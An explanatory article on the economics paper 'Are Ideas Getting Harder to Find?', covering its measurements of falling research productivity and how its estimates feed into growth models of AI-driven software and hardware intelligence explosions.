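# "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" and its role in models of AI takeoff

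## How the paper measured research productivity, and what it found

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, studies how much research it takes to keep technology improving at a steady rate. It compares research effort with technical progress in the US economy as a whole and in computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. In almost every case, effort had risen steeply while progress had held steady or slowed, so each researcher was adding less to growth than before. The paper is now often cited in debates about economic stagnation, and AI forecasters have used its equation to ask whether automated research would speed up or fade.

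### The hypothesis under test

The method starts from an identity, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set out in a working paper of the same title:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Growth here means growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the usual economy-wide measure of technology, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers by definition. The open question is whether research productivity stays constant over time.

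Paul Romer's 1990 growth model assumes that a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. In the model, a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. Much of the growth literature adopted this assumption, and it is the null hypothesis of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"

Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had grown enormously while economic growth had not sped up, which suggested that research productivity was falling. Several economists replied in the late 1990s that the aggregate data could be misleading. A larger economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product might be flat and research productivity within each product line might be constant. Bloom and his co-authors tested that reply by studying chips, crops and diseases, because a growing variety of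 products can do little to distort the measurement within a narrow field.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, measured as the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of people the money could hire, which the paper calls the effective number of researchers. It starts from spending because most of the available data are in dollars and research budgets pay for equipment and materials as well as salaries. Dividing growth by dollars alone would make research productivity appear to fall even if it were constant. In an economy with constant research productivity that spends a fixed share of output on research, the research budget rises with technology while the growth rate stays the same, so growth per dollar falls. Wages also rise with technology, so dividing the budget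 by the wage removes this effect.

### The results

For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress as average TFP growth in each decade since the 1930s. It measures effort by dividing national investment in "intellectual property products" by the skilled wage. That investment is mostly research and development, but it also includes software, books, music and films. Effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and the slowdown in TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

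Computer chips are the best-known case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues assumed that rate was constant from 1971 to 2014 and added up the research spending of about 40 chip makers and equipment suppliers. Research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

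The size of the fall depends on which firms' research is counted. Weighting each firm's research budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives an 8-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but that figure deserves little weight because it mostly reflects Intel's growth from 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The headline figure has a milder version of this problem, because any early research missing from the records would exaggerate the decline. The authors tried to limit this by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. When they replaced transistor counts with the chip industry's own TFP growth, research productivity fell between 5-fold and 13-fold (Bui 2025, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, slides on the published paper).

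"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares growth in yield per acre for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with public and private research on each crop between 1969 and 2009. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better seed rose between 6-fold and 23-fold, and its productivity fell in all four crops, with the largest fall, 52-fold, in corn. When research on crop protection, such as pesticides, is included, the declines are smaller in three of the crops, and research productivity in cotton rises by 1.3% a year.

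"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" used a different measure for medicine, because life expectancy grows by a roughly steady number of years per decade, not by a steady percentage. It estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from a disease and divided them by the number of scientific publications on that disease, or by the number reporting clinical trials. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight per clinical-trial publication in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Cancer research had become more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, so research in some fields may get easier before it gets harder. Over the whole period from 1975 to 2006, the number of years saved per publication, for all cancers together, fell only 1.2-fold.

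Firm-level data are broader but cruder. Among 469 listed companies with usable records over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold, while research productivity, measured as sales growth per effective researcher, fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12% of these firms and stayed roughly constant at only about 4%. Sales can grow for reasons unrelated to new ideas, and the main sample excludes decades in which a firm's sales shrank, though research productivity still declines when those firms are included. The published version adds confidential US Census records, which also cover private companies. In that sample, research productivity fell by 7.8% a year, or by 6.0% a year when research effort is measured by the number of scientists instead of spending.

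| Field and measure of progress | Period | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, TFP | 1930s–2014 | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 3.1 |
| Chips, transistor count | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
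| Breast cancer, years of life saved per trial | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold | none |
| Listed firms, sales | three decades | up 3.8-fold | down 9.2-fold | 1.1 |

The pattern may also hold outside the United States. Nintil, a blog on science and progress, cites a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method abroad.

### The idea production function

The last column of the table comes from an equation that turns the finding into a model. Economists call it an idea production function, and it gives the speed at which a technology improves:

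growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

A is the level the technology has reached, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. The difficulty exponent, β, sets how steeply research productivity falls as the technology improves. At β = 0 the equation becomes Romer's, and each researcher keeps producing the same percentage gain indefinitely. When β is above zero, every advance makes the next percentage gain take more research. The parallel-work exponent, λ, allows for the possibility that twice as many people working at the same time produce less than twice the progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

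Take λ = 1 first, as the authors did. If A grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side must be constant too, so the growth of S has to cancel the drag from A^(−β) exactly. That drag is β times the growth rate of A. Hence:

growth rate of A = growth rate of S ÷ β

When research productivity is falling, steady growth in technology requires steady growth in research effort. Jones introduced models of this kind, called semi-endogenous growth models, in 1995. In these models, a larger research workforce raises the level of technology but raises its growth rate only temporarily. At the measured rate of decline in research productivity, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to maintain its growth rate.

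The equation also explains why chips have the smallest positive β in the paper even though their research productivity falls faster than the wider economy's, at 6.8% a year against 5.1%. β measures how much research productivity falls per unit of progress, and chips make far more progress in a year. Research productivity in chips falls by about 7% a year while the technology grows by 35%, and 7/35 gives a β of 0.2. In the wider economy, research productivity falls by about 5% a year while TFP grows by only about 1.5%, which puts β above 3. A doubling of transistor density therefore lowers chip researchers' productivity by about 13%, while a doubling of TFP lowers the productivity of researchers in general by almost 90%. Bloom and colleagues think research effort on chips grew so fast because demand for computing was strong enough to fund ever more research in a field where the difficulty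 rises slowly.

The economy-wide estimate of β is uncertain. The published value is 3.1, and the 2017 draft had 3.4. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) reports values of 2.5 and 2.6 using two other wage series. The value for chips stayed at 0.2 throughout.

λ is softer still. With λ in the equation, steady growth equals λ times the growth of effort, divided by β, so long-run growth rates pin down only the ratio of the two exponents. The authors set λ to 1 partly because economists do not agree on its value, and partly because duplication should matter less when research expands gradually than when it doubles within a year. As a check they tried λ = 3/4. The decline in chips then slows from 6.8% to 5.1% a year, and nearly all the other declines survive in the same weakened form.

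### Disputes over the benchmark and the measurements

In *Must-Read*, a short note on an early draft, Brad DeLong (2017) found it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal state of affairs. Chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, increasing about 32 million-fold, while the draft estimated that research effort had risen 25-fold. DeLong was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million took 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two. Measured in transistors, the average researcher had become more than a million times as productive. In a second note, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he again asked why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

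"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as a proportional improvement. It acknowledges that this definition is a convenience and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" It keeps this benchmark because growth theory assumed it and because people care about percentage growth in living standards.

Multiplying both sides of the equation by A shows that the absolute gain per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β). Where β is below 1, as in chips, absolute gains per researcher rise as the technology improves, and DeLong is right that "harder" is a strange word for it. Where β is above 1, absolute gains fall too. In the economy as a whole, TFP roughly tripled while research productivity fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher fell more than tenfold. Absolute gains also fell in medicine, where research productivity was already measured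 in years of life rather than percentages.

Another doubt is whether ideas can be measured well enough to tell if they are getting harder to find. An OECD review accepts that any test needs some proxy for ideas, and compares several measures of particular technologies with the research behind them. As Bui summarises it, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defends its finding by pointing to the size of the gap between research effort and growth. Research effort typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so constant research productivity would require the true growth rate to double as often, and nobody has observed anything like that. Even if official statistics have always missed a percentage point of growth, research effort has still risen 23-fold. Missing inputs, such as knowledge that spills over from other fields, are a more difficult problem. They would bias the result only if they had grown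 more slowly than the research the paper counted, which is possible but would have to be true in field after field.

### Rival explanations of the decline

Even if the decline in research productivity is real, it could have causes other than ideas getting harder to find. The simplest possible cause is that when a profession grows many times over, later recruits may be less able than early ones, which would lower output per person.

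Dividing by the wage is meant to allow for this, since a less able researcher earns less and so counts as less than one effective researcher. The correction's accuracy depends on how well pay reflects research talent. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also acknowledges that because more people now go to college, the average graduate may be less able than in 1960. The wage series would then understate the growth in the wage of a researcher of constant ability, making the decline in research productivity look too steep. One of the two alternative series in the appendix roughly adjusts for this by adding a percentage point a year to wage growth. It lowers the economy-wide β from 3.1 to 2.5, about a fifth, and leaves most of the decline in place.

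Bloom and colleagues also raised the possibility that established companies were shifting to "defensive" research, which protects their market position without adding much to technology. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) models one version of this. In the model, large incumbents hire researchers partly to keep them away from potential rivals, which works because the supply of researchers responds only weakly to pay. Research spending rises and TFP growth falls, as in the US data. The model is a serious alternative explanation for the aggregate figures, but it less obviously explains the results for crops, where much of the research is public, or for deaths from heart disease.

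Other critics accept the paper's numbers but dispute its title, as in the blog post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, reports that others locate the problem in the markets that turn discoveries into products. On that view, researchers are as inventive as before, but their ideas produce less growth. This could explain falling research productivity when it is measured by TFP or company sales, since both depend on what happens after the invention. It doesn't explain the case of chips well, because transistor density is a property of the product itself, and it kept growing at 35% a year while research spending multiplied.

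"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also leaves open the possibility that research productivity is falling within every existing product line but constant in the invention of new ones. This could be true only if all the extra researchers had gone into the existing lines. The authors thought this unlikely because they knew of no growth model that would produce such a split while population was growing, but they had no data to rule it out.

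Nicholas Ritter's essay, published on the science-policy site Macroscience in November 2026, distinguishes the slowdown in science from its cause, and most of these disputes depend on that distinction. He argues that the paper mainly establishes the slowdown, meaning less growth per unit of research. The claim that ideas are getting harder to find is about the cause. Ritter gives two reasons to believe it: researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and each generation has to learn more before it reaches the frontier. Benjamin Jones's earlier finding that inventors were older at their first patent and worked in larger teams supports the second reason. The main competing explanation blames universities and the agencies that fund them, and Ritter thinks the White House science office leans toward it.

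The meaning of β depends on which of these explanations is right. The idea production function makes research productivity depend only on the level of technology, so an estimate of β from the data reflects the whole decline, whatever caused it. If defensive hiring or badly run funding agencies caused part of the decline, then 3.1 overstates how fast ideas themselves get harder to find. In a research effort without those problems, productivity would fall more slowly as technology advanced, whether people or AI systems did the work.

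## From falling research productivity to a condition for explosive growth

Technology improved steadily in the twentieth century because governments and companies kept hiring more researchers. Better technology, such as denser chips, did little to increase the number of researchers. Models of AI takeoff change this one assumption. In these models, AI systems can do research, so better AI amounts to more researchers.

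### When the technology supplies its own researchers

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, and let C be the computing power available for research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the research workforce is:

S = C × A

Putting this into the idea production function gives:

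growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × (C × A)^λ = α × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Multiplying both sides by A turns the growth rate into dA/dt, the absolute speed at which A rises:

dA/dt = α × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Each advance now makes the next one harder to find, through β, but it also adds researchers to look for it, through λ. With computing power fixed, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if λ is smaller.

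The same condition is often written as r > 1, where r, the returns to research, is λ divided by β. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe r as the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research effort behind it doubles. By this measure, 200 people working for a year put in twice the effort of 100 people. If doubling the effort more than doubles the software, the AI workforce also more than doubles, and the next doubling comes sooner than the last.

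The table shows the range of behaviour the formula gives with λ = 1, computing power fixed, and values of β taken from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?".

| β | Exponent on A in dA/dt | r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (US economy) | −1.1 | 0.32 | 4.3 times as long | fades |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the same | steady exponential |
| 0.2 (chips) | 1.8 | 5 | 57% as long | explodes |
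| 0 (Romer's assumption) | 2 | infinite | half as long | explodes |

At β = 0.2, if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about seven months and the third about four. The doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and A reaches infinity after roughly two years and four months. Economists call this a singularity. The model must have stopped describing reality by that point, since physical limits or some other obstacle would stop this growth.

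As the last row shows, AI that did all the research would always cause an explosion under Romer's assumption. If research productivity falls, the size of β determines whether an explosion occurs.

Doubts about λ matter less here than they might seem to, because historical growth rates determine the ratio r itself. Lowering λ from 1 to 3/4 lowers the estimate of β in proportion and leaves r unchanged. It does affect how fast growth accelerates. At r = 5, the growth rate rises with A to the power 0.6 instead of 0.8.

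*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives the same equation but uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, instead of the returns to research. Its condition for a singularity is also "r > 1", and it is met in the same cases. For chips, Ord's r would be 1.8, while the returns to research are 5.

Ord traces the idea of feeding AI labour back into such equations to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999. He notes that A measures only how efficiently AI labour runs, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of labour, with each AI worker no cleverer than before. He regards the equation as something of a lower bound, because AI workers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

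### Why β depends on the units

β has no meaning apart from the way A is measured. Suppose someone replaces A with A^k, for instance by measuring the width of a transistor instead of the number that fit on a chip. The new measure grows k times as fast, while research effort stays the same, so β becomes β/k.

The number of transistors that fit in a given area is inversely proportional to the square of their width, so k is one half. Measured by width, the β for chips would therefore be 0.4 instead of 0.2, though the engineers did the same work. Likewise, if capital earns a third of income, long-run output per person rises with TFP to the power 1.5, and a β of 3.1 for TFP becomes about 2.1 for output per person. Because β depends on the measure used, Bloom and colleagues reported no β for medicine.

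The rule that λ must exceed β therefore holds only in units where doubling A doubles the research workforce. More generally, if the workforce grows with A^m, growth accelerates when λ × m exceeds β. A change of units divides m and β by the same factor k, so it doesn't affect whether growth accelerates. So the β values of 3.1 for TFP and 0.2 for transistors aren't enough to tell which field would grow explosively under automation. We also need to know how much research labour a doubling of each technology would supply.

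Davidson and colleagues define the link between software progress and labour by counting any improvement as one doubling if it helps AI do research as much as doubling its running efficiency would. For chips, the link has to be estimated. With twice the computing power, developers can run twice as many copies of an AI system, but they can also train a better one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this second effect might double r.

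### Several fields of research at once

AI would improve chips and the wider economy as well as software. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who can work on software or on the next chips, and a richer economy can pay for more of both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links as a network in which progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. It takes β from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" for the economy (3.1) and for chips (0.2), and assumes a value of about 1 for software, which the 2020 paper did not study.

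Their result is that growth becomes explosive when the feedback loops between sectors, taken together, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A stripped-down version with λ = 1 shows how the terms combine:

(automated share of software research ÷ β for software) + (automated share of chip research ÷ β for chips) + economic loop > 1

The first two terms represent the technological loop. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in chip research. Doubling chip performance doubles the AI workforce, which raises total research input by about 15% (a factor of 2 to the power 0.2), but it also cuts the productivity of chip research by about 13%. These effects cancel exactly, so the threshold for chip research on its own is 20%, which equals β. When software is included, the two terms add because AI labour depends on the product of software efficiency and chip performance, so progress in either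 field helps both.

In the economic loop, higher output funds more research and computing power. The β of 3.1 limits how much the loop gains from research in the wider economy, but higher output buys more chips at any level of technology.

With these inputs, growth in the Davidson and colleagues model becomes explosive at 13% automation in every sector, at 17% in software and chip research together, or at 20% in chip research alone. Automating software research alone is borderline even at 100%, because the model assumes that β for software is 1.

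At full automation, software contributes 1 to the sum and chips contribute 5. A threshold of 13% everywhere implies a total of about 7.7, which leaves about 1.7 for the economic loop. The choice of 0.2 is worth testing because chips supply nearly two thirds of the feedback.

Bloom and colleagues obtained a β of 0.3 with each of their two alternative wage series when they used the industry's TFP instead of transistor counts. The right-hand column below, which is in neither paper, shows the sum above recalculated with 0.3 and the other terms unchanged.

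| Research that AI automates | Threshold with β = 0.2 for chips | Threshold with β = 0.3 for chips (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sector | 13% | about 17% |
| Software and chips | 17% | 23% |
| Chips alone | 20% | 30% |
| Software alone | borderline at 100% | borderline at 100% |

Research productivity falls faster with the main wage series, by 5.6% a year when Bloom and colleagues count research broadly. That would put β closer to 0.4 and the threshold for chips alone near 40%. The thresholds are therefore sensitive to how progress in chips is measured, but all of them stay well below full automation. Neither measure is quite right for AI, where the useful quantity is computation per dollar.

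In a 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues estimated the same number differently. They started from r = 5 for chip technology, then cut it to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research and that equipment and materials make up the rest. They raised it to 6 because more computing power can train better AI, then lowered it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. They lowered it again, without saying by how much, because some experts think the current way of making chips is approaching physical limits. Their final estimate is "comfortably above 1", and they see a roughly 65% chance that automated chip research alone would make progress accelerate.

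A modest amount of automation can satisfy the condition for explosive growth and still leave decades of nearly ordinary progress. If AI did 25% of chip research, just above the threshold, each doubling of chip performance would take only about 3% less time than the one before. The doubling time would halve only after about 20 doublings, a million-fold improvement in performance.

The faster scenario in the 2026 paper assumes much more automation, with software research fully automated and the other sectors 5% automated. Davidson and colleagues' simulation of this scenario, matched to recent trends in AI progress, reached a singularity within six years. Before counting the economic loop, software contributes 1 to the simplified sum and chips contribute 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 0.25. Using 0.3 instead of 0.2 for chips lowers their contribution to 0.17, which still leaves the total above 1.

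This scenario depends more heavily on the assumption about software. Without the economic loop, the total falls below 1 if software's β is higher than about 1.3, or higher than 1.2 when β for chips is 0.3. The simulation is best read as showing that a small contribution from other sectors can push software past the threshold if it is already close. The paper also considers bottlenecks, where tasks still done by people slow down the rest, and finds that they do not overturn the result if automation spreads quickly enough.

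### Automating production as well as research

Several growth models predict explosive growth even with a β as high as the US economy's 3.1, provided AI can also do the work of producing goods and services. On its own, that β looks like strong evidence against an explosion, because it gives the clearest case of fading progress in the table of doublings above.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set out the argument in a review of the case for and against such growth. In today's economy, companies can build more machines, but they can't build more workers. If AI can replace workers, everything that goes into production can be bought with output. Output is then:

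output = A × K^κ

Here A is TFP, and K is all accumulated capital, including the computers and robots that do the work. The capital exponent, κ, determines how much output rises when K doubles. If a second, identical set of factories, machines and AI workers produces as much as the first, κ is 1. (Erdil and Besiroglu write β for κ and φ for the difficulty exponent.)

Suppose that the economy doubles both its capital and its cumulative research. With κ = 1, the extra capital alone doubles output. The extra research raises TFP by a further 25%, because r is 0.32 and 2 to the power 0.32 is about 1.25. Output rises 2.5-fold from a doubling of inputs, so there is proportionally more to reinvest in the next round, and growth accelerates. The general condition is:

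r + κ > 1

With r = 0.32, κ needs to be only 0.68. Research no longer has to sustain the whole loop, because capital accumulation provides most of the feedback and better technology provides the rest. A higher β reduces technology's contribution but doesn't eliminate it. The β of 2.5 in the paper's appendix would put the required κ at 0.60, and the 3.4 in its 2017 draft would put it at 0.71. Disputes over the economy-wide estimate of β therefore hardly affect this argument, though they would matter a great deal if AI could automate only research.

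Land and raw materials are the most obvious reason for κ to be less than 1, since investment can't create more of them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, report that natural resources account for less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5% after full automation, κ would be about 0.95, well above what Erdil and Besiroglu's condition requires.

Trammell and Korinek find that automation raises long-run growth more than tenfold when the land share is 5%, even if TFP grows at a constant rate that AI doesn't affect. This growth is exponential, not explosive in the strict sense. Their calculation assumes that machines can partly substitute for scarce resources. If production needed resources in nearly fixed proportions, scarcity would eventually stop the growth.

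They conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might or might not. That fits the thresholds above, because research alone accelerates only if its returns (r) exceed 1, and r is about a third in the US economy as a whole.

Erdil and Besiroglu add a calculation that assumes no technological progress. They estimate that the computing hardware needed to match one human worker costs about $15,000, based on a rough figure for the computation done by the brain. At that price, an economy that saved about 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year by building more AI workers. They define "explosive growth" as growth above 30% a year, so the term covers fast growth at a constant rate as well as growth that keeps accelerating.

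History offers some support for the mechanism. For most of the past, extra food supported extra people, who farmed more land and found better ways to farm. According to Davidson and colleagues, world population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million, then 660 years to double again, then 140. This feedback loop broke when rising incomes began to lead to smaller families, and AI workers could restore it. Other accounts of economic history emphasize institutions more than population size, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept these as a reason to be less confident. They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

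In an earlier model, from 2018, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. AI's effect on growth in the model depends on what is left for people to do. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, AI that automates research can raise the growth rate or produce a singularity in some versions of the model. In others, growth stays limited even when nearly every task is automated, because a few essential tasks improve slowly and hold back the rest.

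### Which numbers other models use

Tom Davidson, who worked on both of the Davidson papers above, had applied this line of economics to AI forecasting in two earlier reports. His 2021 report was about the world economy, so the relevant estimate from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the one for TFP. He argued that AI able to replace labour could bring back accelerating growth even though ideas get harder to find, and he tentatively gave a 30% probability to growth above 30% a year this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. In his 2023 report on how computing power drives AI progress, he estimated an r of about 5 for hardware research, the same value that the paper's β of 0.2 for chips implies when λ is 1.

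*GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, uses the same kind of semi-endogenous equation but lets users change the returns to research and limit how efficient hardware can become. Investment pays for computing power and for research that makes hardware and software more efficient. The resulting AI automates work, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

*GATE* leaves out TFP growth unrelated to AI, which is where a β of 3.1 would normally be used. Its research loop depends on the returns to hardware and software research. The 2020 paper's study of chips provides evidence on hardware, but estimates for software have to come from other sources.

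## Estimating the returns to research on AI software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, produced the estimates of r for software that most later work starts from. Their simplest method follows from the idea production function. If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady exponential rates, then:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

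In computer vision, the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. The number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.45 times for each doubling of researchers.

This shortcut, which Erdil and colleagues call the naive method, can give very inaccurate estimates when growth is not steady. For example, a team of constant size still makes progress, but its effort has a growth rate of zero, so the formula would give it an infinite r.

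### Chess engines, computer vision and other software

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much stronger each new version is, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into efficiency, with about 99 rating points equal to a doubling of computing power. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4.

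Erdil and colleagues then fitted the full equation to 255 observations, allowing for random noise and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions. This gave an r of 0.83, about a third of the naive figure and just below the acceleration threshold of 1. The standard error is 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value above 1. Developers may test more when a line of work looks promising, and the researchers had no way to correct for that.

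For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They began with a broad prior for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 38, and updated it on that one observation. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on each subject.

| Field | Growth in efficiency | Naive r | Fitted r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
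| Computer vision | doubles every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | doubles every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The ranges for the last four fields are 90% intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. That estimate also relies on one of the weakest inputs, a two-year doubling time. Erdil and colleagues inferred the doubling time by combining Moore's law with a statement in a paper's abstract that algorithms have had at least as much impact as hardware.

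Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, gives the most weight to the chess data and finds no strong evidence that software alone could drive explosive growth. It also notes that the feedback equation requires a measure of how efficiently AI runs, but the vision data measure how efficiently it trains, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how much experience it needs.

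Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed the 2020 paper's data on the US economy. They estimated an r of about 0.25, close to the 0.32 implied by Bloom and colleagues' β. But TFP and the number of researchers rose so closely together that, for estimating λ and β separately, the 66 annual observations contain about as much information as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that extra research had no effect on TFP growth (λ = 0). This reflects the weakness of the data and is not evidence that research is useless, but it means that the economy-wide r depends on assuming that the measured research drove the measured progress. The chess data did support a link between research and progress.

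Newer estimates are no more precise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an updated estimate of 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and an estimate of 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). Both come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who reused the Bayesian method with counts of published papers.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI can do all AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to estimate how far and how fast it would go. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it in five steps to fit a company whose AI systems do all the research while its computing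 power stays fixed.

| Adjustment | Calculation | r | Basis for the size of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 1.4 × 2 | 2.8 | small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Improvements made after training | 2.8 × 1.45 | 4 | judgement |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 4 × 0.75 | 3 | judgement |
| Hardware scale stops growing | 3 × 9/16 | 1.7 | two measured doubling times |
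| Returns worsen over time | 1.7 − 0.5 | 1.2 | a guess about the limits of software |

The estimate rises to 2.8 because developers can use more efficient training, just as they can use extra chips, to build a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that a doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human workers suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 would give a final estimate of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give 1.5.

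The vision figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompting and software that lets a model use tools. Davidson and Houlden raise r to 4 to include them, but give no data for the size of the increase. Without this increase, the final figure would be about 0.8, and progress would slow.

They then lower r to 3 because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. They keep the cut small because, they argue, the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and companies have not been able to afford more of these over time. Such a small cut is hard to reconcile with another part of their model, which gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in research. If the two had grown equally fast, holding compute fixed would halve r to 2, and the final figure would again be about 0.8. A cut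 of only a quarter implies that useful experiment compute grew about a third as fast as the research workforce.

The next adjustment accounts for growth in hardware. As computers grew, researchers could make easy gains with algorithms that only work at larger scales, and those gains would end if the stock of chips were fixed. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had measured progress towards a fixed level of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and found a doubling time of 16 months instead of 9. Multiplying the estimate by 9/16 gives 1.7. Progress towards a fixed accuracy is only a loose match for progress on a fixed stock of chips, because the hardware needed to reach that accuracy shrinks over time.

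In the last step, Davidson and Houlden cite "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" and an earlier study by Nagy and colleagues to support the claim that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software. They expect software to become more like those other fields. To quantify this, they assume that software can improve by ten more orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and that r falls by 0.17 with each one until it reaches zero. An improvement of three orders of magnitude by 2030 would lower r by about 0.5.

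The 2020 paper is better evidence for the direction of this step than for its size. Its r is far below 1.4 for the US economy but 5 for chips, and comparisons between fields depend on how researchers measure progress in each one. The 0.5 comes from the assumed distance to the limits, which Davidson and Houlden describe as a massive remaining uncertainty.

The starting point and the hardware step are based on measurements, the capability step is partly based on them, and the other three numbers in the chain are mostly judgement. The result also depends on the starting point, since the same steps turn the updated estimate for vision into about 1.1 and the one for language models into about 1.6.

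### How fast the explosion would be

Davidson and Houlden use a simple rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when AI labour doubles. It is set at 0.3, which is a λ of 0.6 multiplied by labour's weight of 0.5.

At r = 1.2, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. At r = 0.8, the exponent is 0.075, so each doubling takes about 5% longer. Both changes are small, even though the two values of r are on opposite sides of the threshold.

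Much of the speed in their forecast comes instead from the jump in research speed when AI automates the work. They imagine AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Estimates of the resulting speed-up in software progress, from surveys of AI researchers, an analysis of possible time savings and a simple economic model, mostly fall between 5-fold and 28-fold. They use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. By their measure, software has recently doubled about every three months, so an 8-fold speed-up would mean a doubling about every 11 days.

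They also assume that r falls with each doubling until software reaches its limits, which they put between 6 and 16 years of progress away at recent rates. In the median case, r drops below 1 after seven or eight doublings, and by then the doubling time has shrunk by only about 14%.

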